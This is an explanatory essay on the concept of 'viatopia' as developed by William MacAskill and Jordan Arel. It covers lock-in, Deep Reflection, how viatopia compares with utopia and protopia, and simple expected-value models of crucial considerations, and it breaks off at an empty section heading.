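# Jordan Arel on viatopia: a path toward good futures instead of a fixed utopia

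## Where the idea came from and what the word means

Viatopia is an intermediate state of society from which people are likely to reach a near-best future, even though nobody has decided in advance what that future is. A near-best future is a long-term outcome with most of the value that was ever achievable. The philosopher William MacAskill introduced the word, and in a January 2026 essay he explains it as "by way of this place". Jordan Arel, an independent researcher, had been working on a similar idea under other names. In October 2025, Arel adopted MacAskill's word in a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

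Viatopia is a name for the condition a society would have to be in to find out what a very good future would contain and to act on what it found. The idea is for people who want the distant future to go very well but cannot aim at a finished design, because they admit they do not know what such a future would contain.

### Background

Longtermism is the view that the long-term future is one of the things society should really care about. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill distinguished this from strong longtermism, the view that the long-term future is the most important thing. He thought the difference hardly matters in practice yet. He guessed that society spends about 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and said he would be very happy with 1%.

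Most longtermist work has focused on existential risk, the danger of permanently losing nearly all of the future's value. Extinction is the clearest case, but people could also survive into an irreversibly bad future. The Forum's notice *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) gives as examples a future full of suffering, one under an immortal dictator, and pre-industrial scarcity that never ends. Trajectory change is work that raises the value of the future by some means other than preventing extinction. The philosopher Nick Beckstead originally used the term more broadly, to include preventing extinction, but Arel (2025), in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, follows MacAskill's narrower use. Trajectory change still overlaps with reducing existential risk, since stopping an immortal dictator does both. Arel is interested in comparing extinction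 with everything else that could go wrong.

Path dependence means that early choices make some later outcomes more likely and others harder to reach. Lock-in is path dependence at its strongest, when values, institutions or outcomes have become extremely hard to reverse. For Arel, this could happen deliberately, if a group with a decisive advantage imposed its values, or without anyone planning it, if a new technology spread and the knowledge could not be withdrawn. Arel also counts extinction as lock-in, along with worldwide agreement on values after exhaustive reflection, which Arel would welcome.

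A little path dependence can grow into lock-in step by step. MacAskill gives an example in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, a short piece for the strategy research organisation Forethought. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

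MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity would deliberate before taking irreversible steps. As Arel describes it, the period would begin once the world was safe from existential catastrophe and could last from centuries to millions of years. Humanity would hold back high-stakes technological and social change while it worked on moral philosophy and its long-term goals. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

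### Arel's route to the idea

Arel's version of the idea began in an unpublished book manuscript, drafted in 2021 before Arel came across effective altruism. The manuscript, with the working titles "Ways to Save the World" and "Paths to Utopia", was about broad social mechanisms that would prevent existential risk, improve people's values and make the near future better at the same time. Arel found the longtermist movement in January 2022 and was disappointed that most of its members preferred narrow work, such as technical AI safety, to these broad strategies. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published later that year, was more encouraging because it put trajectory change on a par with extinction risk.

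Two years later Young (2024), in *If there were another discussion week*, asked the Forum's users what they wanted to debate. Arel replied on 10 July 2024 with a request for trajectory change as a cause area, arguing that it might matter as much for the long-term future as existential risk. The Forum held its Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025, though Arel does not know whether the request influenced it. Users marked on a scale whether the next talented person or donation should go toward reducing the chance of extinction or raising the value of the futures in which we survive. "Extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world in which conscious AI systems lived good lives after killing every human would not have counted as extinction. Arel reports that the average vote barely favored better futures.

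Arel began an essay called "Deep Reflection" for that week but badly overran the deadline. The essay took about half a year, reached 35,000 words and is still unfinished. No post under that name had appeared in Arel's list of Forum posts by 11 September 2026. Arel published a summary on 29 June 2025, when the project was called "Optimal Reflection". In it, Arel asked for reviewers and declined to endorse any of the conclusions yet.

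Deep Reflection means examining all crucial considerations to work out how to reach the best achievable future, and then acting on the result. "Crucial consideration" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, used here for any factor that could materially change the value of the future. The long reflection is one candidate for this process. Another is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI predict what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, and carry that out. Under Good Reflective Governance, from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, institutions would keep re-examining their own goals and past decisions for as long as they lasted, rather than settling them in one final session.

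Arel did not expect the world to start Deep Reflection without preparation. The June summary therefore uses "seed reflection" for a process or state of humanity that reliably evolves into Deep Reflection, and "meta-reflection" for present-day research into how to design either. The main example of seed reflection is a society that is already extremely good to live in and very likely to develop into Deep Reflection. Arel said this society was both the subject of the unpublished book and "what I believe William MacAskill calls 'Viatopia'".

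Arel asked MacAskill for comments on the work, and MacAskill shared his own series, *Better Futures*, whose main claim is that more is at stake in making the future excellent than in making sure there is one. Arel concluded that "Paths to Utopia" and "seed reflection" meant much the same thing as viatopia, and adopted MacAskill's word.

Arel credits MacAskill with the term and says they reached similar ideas independently. That may well be true, but the public record isn't enough to settle it. The 2021 draft would be the best evidence, but it has never been made public, and the June 2025 summary already contains both "seed reflection" and "viatopia". An August 2022 post by Arel about coming to longtermism alone shows a long-standing interest in the far future, but doesn't establish where this particular idea came from.

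Reading MacAskill also led Arel to give cooperation a more central place. Arel had thought largely in terms of power, with the priority being to influence whichever party gained a decisive strategic advantage, and still thinks such an advantage could matter in some scenarios. Arel also took from *Better Futures* the distinction between pursuing the good *de re* and pursuing it *de dicto*. People who pursue it *de re* are attached to particular outcomes that they now believe to be good, while people who pursue it *de dicto* want whatever is in fact good and would change course if they learned that they had been wrong about what that was. A society that cannot yet describe the future it is aiming for needs people who pursue the good *de dicto*.

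### Three wordings

Arel defines viatopia in more than one way, and the definitions are not equivalent. In the overview of the October series, *Building Cooperative Viatopia* (2025), Arel quotes MacAskill's phrase "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes" and also paraphrases viatopia as an "intermediate societal state that helps humanity converge toward ideal futures". In *Viatopia and Buy-In* (2025), Arel instead quotes "a society that is on-track to achieve some near-best outcome", from MacAskill's piece on bootstrapping.

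"Can guide itself" describes an ability, which a society could have but fail to use well. "On-track" is a stronger condition because it forecasts that the society will probably use that ability well. Arel's paraphrase differs from both. "Ideal" is a higher standard than "near-best", and "converge" suggests that people who start with different values will come to agree, which neither of MacAskill's phrases requires.

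Arel's use of "convergence" is deliberate, because it also appears in the June summary. In that summary, however, humanity converges on a process of reflection, and people can agree to keep thinking without agreeing on what they will conclude. If Arel's paraphrase is read the same way, it is much closer to MacAskill. The "on-track" wording is still the clearest of these, and MacAskill kept it when he wrote about the subject again in January 2026.

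### What a viatopia would be like

MacAskill sketched viatopia in one sentence when he released *Better Futures* in 2025. He listed four features, qualified them with "plausibly", and left further discussion for later.

Existential risk would be very low in a viatopia, because a society that might collapse or fall to a dictator in the next decade is not on track for any particular future.

In a viatopia, many different moral points of view could flourish. MacAskill expects a great deal more moral progress, so he thinks people today should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. If he is right, the best moral view may be one that few people now hold, and a society that suppressed it would lose the chance to learn from it.

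Many possible futures would still be open, meaning that society would have avoided lock-in. This conflicts with safety, because keeping existential risk very low permanently requires closing off some futures. Arel accepts this and, in the June summary, calls for locking in existential security and the process of reflection, arguing that without lock-in any success would eventually come undone. Arel has also suggested that society could lock in freedom of choice, so that people permanently keep their options.

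Major decisions would come out of thoughtful, reflective processes. MacAskill's sentence leaves open which processes to use, and Arel adds the most on that question.

All of these conditions concern the path toward a near-best future and leave open how people would live in it. They are also imprecise. MacAskill's sentence has no figure for "very low" risk and no test for a reflective decision, so two people could accept the description and disagree about whether a given society fits it.

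### Viatopia as a route to Deep Reflection

MacAskill has called getting closer to viatopia the key priority in the world today. Arel agrees that it is important but values it mainly as the practical route to Deep Reflection. Arel observes that most people do not care much about optimising the distant future and are far from willing to consider letting one comprehensive inquiry decide it. But a society with abundance, safety and wide personal freedom could win their support on its own merits. If its members also grew wiser over time, they might come to want Deep Reflection and to act on its results, without anyone having persuaded them to support it at the start.

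This makes Arel's viatopia more demanding than MacAskill's in one respect. A society could conceivably reach a near-best future by correcting its mistakes one at a time, without any comprehensive examination. Such a society would fit MacAskill's definition but not obviously Arel's, since Arel writes that an ideal mechanism for viatopia would have "virtually no chance of failing to converge on Deep Reflection". The size of the gap depends on what counts as Deep Reflection, which Arel defines broadly. It includes careful thought at every step, continued indefinitely, which Arel allows may even be preferable to one grand inquiry.

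### The essays of October 2025

Arel wrote the series for a competition connected with *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection of papers by academics and researchers. Four essays are out:

- *Introduction to Building Cooperative Viatopia* comments on two papers from the collection and makes the case that longtermists need practical institutions as well as theory.
- *Why Viatopia is Important* sets out the theoretical argument.
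- *Viatopia and Buy-In* considers what AI companies, governments and the public could each do.
- *Shortlist of Viatopia Interventions* is a catalogue of projects.

Arel announced two more essays. *Hybrid Market* was to describe an economic mechanism that puts a price on the good and bad side effects of people's choices, and *Children's Movement* was to describe a change in how societies raise and educate children. Neither had appeared in Arel's list of posts by 11 September 2026, although both ideas go back to the 2021 draft and are Arel's oldest designs.

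Arel posted the first versions of the four published essays on 21 October 2025 and revised versions on 31 October, and has since labelled the first versions outdated. Arel also renamed the catalogue of projects, which was originally titled *Shortlist of Longtermist Interventions*.

Arel produced the original series in three days, with Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet ghostwriting much of it. According to the note that opens the revised essays, the large majority of the ideas are Arel's own, and the model sometimes expressed them very well. But the competition entries contained obvious errors and subtler ones that Arel found embarrassing. The model tended to describe something as "the best" or "the most important" without strong evidence or any comparison with the alternatives, and it could misstate an idea in prose that sounded perfectly logical. Arel edited heavily and apologises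 for any mistakes that remain.

*Viatopia and Buy-In* is a partial exception, because it is an excerpt from Arel's own unfinished essay on Deep Reflection. The June 2025 summary is also older than the experiment with Claude. Those two texts are the safer guide to what Arel thinks where the wording of an idea matters. Arel warns readers to be wary of the superlatives in the other three essays.

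## How viatopia differs from utopia, dystopia and protopia

Utopia, dystopia and protopia describe what life in a society is like or how it is changing, while viatopia describes a society's prospects. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the average value of the society's possible futures, weighted by their probability. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today, as estimated by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer.

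Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A society with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction has an expected value of 55, so it counts as a viatopia, although few people would call it "on track". MacAskill has another definition for people who doubt that value comes in measurable amounts. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The same society does not meet this definition, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "on track".

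### Utopia

Thomas More coined "utopia" as the name of a fictional island. According to The Immanent Frame's *Utopia now* (2011), he used a Greek prefix of negation, so the word means "no-place". People still use it for something ideal and out of reach. MacAskill criticizes utopianism as a plan, in which people work out the ideal end state for society and then aim for it. That plan requires knowing what the end state is, while aiming for viatopia only requires knowing what would help a society find out.

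MacAskill argues against utopianism from its record. From Plato's *Republic* onward, writers have described perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers. Each generation was confident and, in his view, obviously wrong, so he expects that a utopia designed today would look abhorrent to our descendants. He thinks the record is bad even without the atrocities that people have committed for utopian ideals. His argument depends on those descendants being "more-enlightened". If values merely drift, modern readers are no better placed to judge than Plato was, and their disgust is weak evidence that he was mistaken, although a plan that every later generation would want to undo would still be a poor one.

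David Mathers, in a reply to MacAskill on the Forum, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The essay contains a partial answer. A teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education will help, and lost travellers can know to climb to where they can see the terrain. The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, among them material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

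This is convincing for wealth and safety, but less so for some other items MacAskill lists, such as organising public deliberation so that better arguments win. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. Wei Dai also suspects that much moral talk is competition for status, which nobody wants to admit. On this view, viatopia needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, and the result would have to convince everyone.

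A reader of Forethought's newsletter edition of the essay was blunter, calling the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself". This objection is a bigger problem for Arel than for MacAskill, because Arel's paraphrase of viatopia includes humanity converging. Arel would presumably reply that most people don't need to join the discussion at the start.

### Dystopia

The futurist Kevin Kelly defines dystopia as "a world of all problems". He thinks dystopias come easily to mind because there are far more ways to break something than to get it right, and because collapse makes a good film. In an earlier post, The Technium's *Protopia*, Kelly argued that the lawless dystopias of cinema would not last, since gangs would soon organise into something like a corrupt government. He thought real dystopias were more like the old Soviet Union, which was stifling, bureaucratic and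 ruled by fear. An orderly dystopia may be worse for the long-term future than chaos because it can last.

Avoiding dystopia does not put a society on course for anything better, as Arel points out in a short post about the slang term "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Arel finds the term too vague, but is also unhappy with the more specific "P(AI takeover)", because humanity could avoid a takeover and still end up with an "extremely mediocre" future, or one with suffering on a vast scale.

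Under MacAskill's definition, a poor and frightened society could also be a viatopia. It might have excellent prospects if it was recovering from a disaster with good institutions intact, and MacAskill, unlike Arel, sets no condition on how people live in the meantime.

### Protopia

Kelly coined "protopia" in 2011 for a society that gets slightly better each year, perhaps by one or two percent. The "pro" comes from "progress" and "proceed", and Kelly describes protopia as "more a direction than a destination". He thinks we already live in one. The world might be 49% bad and 51% good. That margin is too small to notice at the time, but the gains compound. If we could measure how good a society is, growth of 1% a year would double that measure in about 70 years, and growth of 2% would double it in about 35.

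Kelly expects there will always be new problems. Ships created shipwrecks and cheap food created obesity, and he expects AI to create the greatest problems people have ever had. He argues that this still adds up to progress, because each round of problems and solutions leaves people with a few more choices. Three hundred years ago most people could be farmers and perhaps blacksmiths or bakers, but their descendants can be mathematicians or web designers. He rejects utopia because he thinks problems drive progress, so a world without them would stagnate. He also thinks that one person's utopia would be another's prison.

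MacAskill groups protopianism with what the philosopher Karl Popper had called "piecemeal engineering" decades earlier. He describes both as holding that people should find the most urgent near-term problems and solve them one by one, rather than act on any big picture of where society is going. He compares this to a hill-climbing algorithm, which takes whatever small step leads upward and so can get stuck on a low hill when the way to a higher one goes down first. A viatopian does not know where the highest hill is either, but would accept a detour to somewhere with a better view.

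MacAskill sees a lot to like in protopianism but thinks it is not enough for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. Many huge problems would arrive together, and people would need some way to rank them. He gives the example of choosing between speeding up AI to cure diseases and create abundance as soon as possible, and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and coordination. Working on the most urgent problem might favour the quick gains even if they damaged humanity's long-term prospects.

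Tristan Katz objected that a positive vision of such a dangerous transition could mislead people when the priority should be to delay it. Jonas Hallgren replied that people find it easier to act on a picture of something good than on a prohibition. Viatopia is compatible with delay, since slowing down is one of the choices MacAskill wants the concept to help with.

MacAskill's description is a little unfair to Kelly, who does have a big picture. Kelly wants people to take the long view, keep increasing options, and build institutions that track asteroids and monitor nuclear weapons, because a catastrophe would interrupt the compounding. Simon, a commenter on the Forum, noticed the overlap and asked for examples where protopians and viatopians would recommend different actions.

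Arel has suggested prohibiting people from leaving the solar system, or perhaps the galaxy, until Deep Reflection is complete. This is a clearer example than MacAskill's choice about the speed of AI. A protopian would have little reason to forbid distant space settlement, because it is not an urgent problem for anyone alive today and would give people more options. A viatopian might forbid it because settlers could make irreversible decisions about the far future.

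MacAskill explicitly contrasts viatopia with protopia, but Arel does not do so in the October essays. Arel's message for the general public even sounds protopian. It is that people would be happy with a better future, would then want a still better one, and could gradually approach the best future. The difference is that Arel does not think society can deal with crucial considerations one by one, because progress on one may do unexpected damage to another.

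### The long reflection

Viatopia is a broader idea than the long reflection. MacAskill thinks the definition of viatopia should not require a long wait, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Arel worries more about haste and doubts that humanity will be patient enough for a comprehensive process, even if superintelligence speeds it up.

In a reply to MacAskill's essay, Arel also described Deep Reflection as "more of an end state" than viatopia, one that would happen just before humanity realised its potential. Another newsletter reader wondered whether viatopia should end at all. A society might keep every answer provisional for eons to avoid committing to a vision that only seemed excellent. This resembles the continuous form of Deep Reflection, but it is hard to call such a society "intermediate".

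### Four test cases

A society could be rich, peaceful and content even though its members had stopped asking whether their values were right. It would not be a dystopia, and it could remain a protopia for centuries if it kept adding new occupations and pastimes. Under MacAskill's definition, whether it is a viatopia depends on whether its values happen to be good enough already, which he would think unlikely if they were anything like today's. Arel, who calls moral progress the "quintessential component" of viatopia, would reject it outright because the whole society has stopped looking for anything better. Arel does not object to some people living in comfort without seeking more. In Arel's viatopia, people who wanted to could stay in modest utopias until the end of time, and Arel admits to being tempted by one, at least for a while.

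Today's liberal democracies with much faster technology are a harder case. Arel doubts that the American system of representative democracy and capitalism would be enough, even with added safeguards against the worst catastrophes. AI that sped up the whole system would also speed up profit-seeking, addictive products, dangerous research and the efforts of groups that want power for themselves. Arel has since written that just speeding up society as it exists could be "quite catastrophic". Competition might push people toward the most profitable technologies even when they were harmful, whereas a well-coordinated society could develop the safest and most useful ones first. Arel is more hesitant in the October essays, calling the current system a sturdy base and allowing that most or even all of it may remain. Arel also thinks there that the system might cope if AI helped policymakers.

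Simon suggested that markets could be the best route to viatopia if governments kept any one superintelligence from dominating and taxed harm done to third parties. Toby Ord replied that the first of the two economic theorems behind this idea guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome can meet that condition even if one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable. The second theorem allows markets to reach the best outcome, but only after a transfer of wealth that might have to be radical. Simon agreed that redistribution was important and still thought existing institutions were a good place to start, though the exchange left open whether they would cope.

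A third case is a world of many different communities coexisting. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this "meta-utopia". Each community pursues its own vision, people are free to leave, and nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. MacAskill says one could read it as a proposal for viatopia. Arel's "metatopia" differs because the communities would themselves be viatopias. They would learn from one another, with enough overall coordination to stop one from destroying another.

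MacAskill's own version of the idea, the "morally exploratory world", relies on free choice to make the best societies win out over time. But people may join a community because it is addictive, and one that encourages very large families could outgrow the others whatever its merits. As Simon's comment about evolution suggests, variety improves things in the long run only if the societies that spread are the ones where life goes well. MacAskill's version doesn't ensure this, so somebody would have to design the system to do so.

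Finally, suppose a benevolent authority forced everyone to reflect on their values until they found better ones. Under MacAskill's formula, this could be a viatopia if its prospects were good enough. However, he counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so anyone who thinks dictatorship spoils whatever it leads to can deny that such a future is near-best. Whether this society is a viatopia therefore depends on a person's moral view. Mathers noticed that MacAskill's essay does not mention concentrated power or wealth, which seems a serious omission given this case.

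Arel sees the case as a conflict between human agency and the value of the future. People sometimes take a path that makes other paths increasingly hard to reach, including some they would have preferred if they could have tried both. Forcing them to reflect first might lead them to a better path, but it would reduce their freedom to choose. Arel wants viatopia to protect both agency and value as well as possible, and calls this a central design problem but doesn't claim to have solved it. Arel has continued to worry about authority, warning in the title of an August 2026 post that some international agreements "may lead to permanent dictatorships".

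### Is there a hidden blueprint?

A viatopia is supposed to leave the destination open, but some of the nineteen entries Arel lists under values that "seem important to promote" already take sides in ethics. Truth-seeking, free speech, diversity and keeping options open would help almost any inquiry. The entries that take sides include increasing wellbeing, reducing suffering, caring about efficiency and scale, and giving no less weight to beings who are far away in space or time. Someone who believes that duties to family, nation or God come first would start the inquiry at a disadvantage.

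Arel also wants the mechanism behind viatopia to be "virtually indestructible" and almost certain to lead to Deep Reflection. That would be reassuring only if the mechanism were right. Arel sees this danger and adds that the mechanism must contain no mistake that would make it a catastrophe in itself, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of this beforehand. Arel admits to a related "chicken and egg problem". Until people know which direction moral progress should take, they will struggle to measure or reward it. A government that rewarded it anyway would have to use somebody's present opinion of what progress is.

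In Arel's defence, the list also includes individual freedom, non-coercion and moral progress. The first entry, altruism, comes with a preference for pursuing the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is in fact good, so people who held these values should be willing to give up any of the others that turned out to be wrong. Arel also wants a very flexible definition of moral progress and AI advisers that leave humans "full agency".

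The objection is still partly right, because Arel leaves the final society open but gives a fairly detailed plan for the character of its citizens. That character looks a lot like the outlook of the effective altruism movement. If schools, markets and AI advisers all encouraged the same nineteen values, fewer people would notice a mistake in them.

A thinner list might avoid some of this. Charbel-Raphaël, another Forum user, doubts that any single framework is enough and proposes combining three. Small and medium-sized communities would experiment with their own positive visions, a "protopia budget" would pay for solving the most pressing problems one by one, and viatopia would be a shared culture that motivates people without dictating the destination. Charbel-Raphaël also drafted six principles for organisations building superintelligence to sign:

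- preserve optionality, with no irreversible lock-in
- distribute power
- keep systems correctable
- protect people's ability to deliberate
- minimise catastrophic risk
- share abundance widely

These are rules about what powerful organisations may do, and nobody has to become more altruistic to follow them. They also help with MacAskill's ranking problem, because under the fifth principle no short-term gain justifies existential harm, so the protopia budget could not be spent on quick benefits that cause such harm. Charbel-Raphaël thinks the shared culture is the hard part, since shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, and cites the UN Charter as evidence that alignment without uniformity is possible. But the Charter is an agreement between governments about how to behave, which is much less than a shared culture.

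## Why Arel thinks viatopia is worth aiming at

Arel's case for viatopia is mainly a case for Deep Reflection. It has four steps:

1. Dozens of considerations, perhaps more than a hundred, affect how valuable the future will be, and mistakes about them multiply.
2. Fixing one of them in isolation can make others worse, so people need to examine them together.
3. As AI makes plans cheap to carry out, choosing the right plan becomes the hard part.
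4. When that happens, people may use whatever designs are ready, so someone should prepare good ones now.

### How mistakes multiply

Arel sorts crucial considerations into four kinds. Normative ones are about what matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status. Empirical ones are about how the world works, such as how societies change over very long periods. Strategic considerations include how rival groups could coordinate, and epistemic ones include how institutions can avoid collective errors. Arel thinks one serious mistake could divide the value of the future by two, ten or more, and that several mistakes would compound.

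Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue along similar lines in *No Easy Eutopia*, a paper in the *Better Futures* series (2025). Their factors are qualities of the future itself, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the factors. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product of five factors averages only about 0.03.

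Arel's list is longer because it also includes whatever people need to understand to reach such a future. This risks counting the same loss twice. For example, the order in which people develop technologies matters because it affects other things, such as the amount of suffering. If the wrong order makes the future ten times worse by causing suffering, that is one tenfold loss, not two. Arel later used the same examples to separate "instrumental" from "terminal" cruxes (crucial considerations) in *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically* (2026). Only the terminal cruxes clearly belong in the multiplication.

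Arel doesn't work through any numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose there are 50 considerations, people have a 90% chance of getting each one right, and every mistake cuts the future's value to a tenth. If the mistakes are independent, each consideration multiplies expected value by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.91. With 50 considerations, the expected value is 0.91⁵⁰, or about 0.9%, of the maximum. The table compares this with a world that has only three considerations.

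| Expected value, as a share of the maximum | 3 considerations | 50 considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Every judgement 90% reliable | 75% | 0.9% |
| Every judgement 95% reliable | 87% | 10% |
| Three judgements certain, any others 90% reliable | 100% | 1.2% |

With 50 considerations, raising the chance of judging each one correctly from 90% to 95% makes the future about eleven times as valuable in expectation. Arel expects this kind of gain from comprehensive reflection. It requires improving all 50 judgements, since improving just one would only raise expected value from about 0.90% to 0.94% of the maximum. The gain also depends on how bad each mistake is. If each one halved the future's value, the same improvement across all 50 would raise expected value from about 8% to 28%, less than fourfold.

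The assumption that the considerations are independent matters even more. Suppose a society gets either all 50 right or all 50 wrong, depending on how well it thinks. Expected value is then about 90% of the maximum at 90% reliability and about 95% at 95%, so the elevenfold gain almost disappears. The real gain is presumably somewhere in between, because the same institutions and habits of thought would affect many of the judgements. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the related point that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet flight is common because people design for it.

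Outcomes also vary widely around these averages. With 50 independent considerations at 90% reliability, people typically make about five mistakes, which leaves a hundred-thousandth of the maximum value. More than half of the expected value comes from the 0.5% chance that they make no mistakes. A future worth a small fraction of the maximum need not be bleak, though. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that even our world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

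A more serious problem is that multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake in the toy model, because people could easily produce a future of negative value. Arel's framework has the same problem if mistakes can only shrink the future's value. It would then treat a galaxy full of suffering as disappointing rather than worse than extinction, and so understate the importance of avoiding the worst outcomes.

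Work on one consideration can also damage another. For example, an international agreement might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe while making permanent dictatorship more likely, a danger Arel has worried about. Arel describes this as "complex cluelessness", where an action could have large long-term effects in either direction and nobody knows how to weigh them. This is a good reason to distrust confident, narrow plans, but it applies to viatopia as well, because new institutions also have unpredictable effects. It is a stronger argument for research and reversible steps than for any particular institution. If the considerations interact strongly, they are also not independent, so simple multiplication gives the wrong answer.

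### Is a fragile future worth working on?

If hundreds of factors multiply to determine a future's value, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* infers that improving the future could then matter more than survival, even if progress were extremely difficult. The researcher Carl Shulman drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their paper, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025). Shulman withdrew only a duplicate of this comment, but Arel calls the comment itself retracted and mistakenly presents it as a critique of the crucial considerations framework.

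Shulman accepts that a very fragile future has more room for improvement, but he argues that people there will still get many of the other factors wrong, whatever anyone does. Even a tenfold improvement, from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹, would leave that future an extreme failure. In other possible worlds, better thinking, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically, and a success there secures the optimum. He would therefore concentrate on preventing anything, such as a permanent dictatorship with strange or terrible aims, from derailing those worlds.

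The table supports him. Making three judgements certain raises expected value by about a third in both worlds, but that is a gain of about 25 percentage points when there are only three considerations and 0.3 points when there are 50. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should act as if there are only three considerations, unless they think the fragile world is more than eighty times as likely or much easier to improve.

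MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. He agreed with Shulman if there were 100 but was less sure if there were five, and he thought the best opportunities might be where a small number of factors multiply. People could also prepare for worlds that get everything right except one factor, or find ways to improve all the factors together. He added that Shulman's argument works if a good future is easy because people will converge on the right values, but not if it is easy because the correct moral view is undemanding. The best outcome on an undemanding view may be worth much less, or much more, than the best outcome on a demanding one, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

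Arel's argument depends on being able to improve all the factors together, and the reply to Shulman relies on automated macrostrategy. Macrostrategy is research on how civilisation as a whole should steer toward a good future. Researchers would break strategic questions into small tasks for AI systems, add checks for bias and error, and chain the tasks together. The systems could suggest considerations that humans had missed and run large numbers of simulations of how different interventions might interact. Arel doesn't think current AI can reliably do this research alone, but proposes building the tools now so that they improve as the models do. Arel expects AI companies to use their best models to improve AI unless someone arranges otherwise.

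It is hard to know whether such tools would make anyone's judgement more reliable. Nobody can check a claim about the far future the way a forecaster can check a prediction about next year. Simulations don't solve this, because someone has to estimate how the considerations interact, which is what we didn't know in the first place. If every analysis used the same AI model, they might all contain the same mistake. Arel has described a plausible way to improve judgement, but has no measure of how much it would improve.

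Arel's reply also moves somewhat closer to Shulman's position, since it recommends acting on broad factors and finding a few good proxies for progress. The January 2026 post goes further by separating "primary" cruxes from "secondary" ones. Getting the primary cruxes right is enough to get everything else right, so people can leave the secondary ones alone for now. At the highest level, Arel names just two primary cruxes, preventing existential catastrophe and achieving Deep Reflection. Arel counts a stable global dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so Shulman's priority now falls under the first.

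With two considerations in place of 50, expected value in the example would be about 83% of the maximum at 90% reliability, if each of the two were as easy to get right as one of the original 50. But Deep Reflection is defined to include getting every other crux right, so replacing the 50 doesn't remove any of the difficulty. A commenter on the post objected similarly that they didn't expect the new categories to make cruxes any easier to identify. Arel admits that the picture becomes "mushy" at a finer level of detail, because different sets of smaller cruxes could each be enough. For instance, either slowing AI down or using AI systems to supervise stronger ones might, in theory, prevent an AI catastrophe.

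The distinction is still useful for deciding what can wait. People could settle later whether a huge population of modestly happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones, as long as nobody has acted irreversibly on the wrong answer. They may have to set rules for claiming other star systems first. Arel's case therefore depends less on the number of considerations than on whether a good process of reflection is achievable.

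### Reflection and preventing extinction

In the June 2025 summary, Arel tentatively estimated that work on reflection was plausibly five times as valuable as AI safety work "on the current margin", meaning for the next bit of effort.

According to the summary, work on preventing extinction and work on achieving reflection are equally valuable if humanity has a 44% chance of avoiding extinction and a 33% chance of achieving reflection, and successful reflection makes the future ten times as valuable. This assumes that both are equally easy to make progress on and that reflection doesn't significantly increase extinction risk.

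A simple model gives the same figures. Let *s* be the chance of survival and *r* the chance that survivors achieve reflection. If an ordinary future is worth 1 and a future with reflection is worth 10, then the expected value is *s*(1 + 9*r*). An extra percentage point of *s* adds 0.01 × (1 + 9*r*), and an extra point of *r* adds 0.01 × 9*s*. When *s* is 0.44 and *r* is 0.33, both come to about 0.04.

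Arel found that even if reflection made the future infinitely valuable, work on reflection would be only 4/3 (44/33) as valuable as preventing extinction. People have to survive to reflect, so raising the value of reflection also raises the value of survival. This is a problem for the argument about multiplying mistakes, because the number of factors of ten at stake barely affects the comparison if Arel's probabilities are about right. If *r* were 1%, the limit would be 44 instead of 4/3, but each extra percentage point would presumably be much harder to get.

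The fivefold advantage must therefore come mostly from how easy it is to make progress. Arel very roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and at most 100 on reflection, and expects the smaller field to have more easy opportunities left. That may be right, but a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do in it. Arel acknowledges that AI safety has concrete proposals to show policymakers, and that reflection still needs a lot of work before it has any.

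Reflection could give society the foresight to avoid catastrophes from technologies that arrive after people have made AI safe. This may be the main benefit of reflection, but Arel left it out. Arel thinks reflection may be just as urgent as AI safety. A powerful group could use moderately capable AI to lock in its values before any AI could take over, because the group already has power and the AI would have to gain it.

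### When plans become cheap

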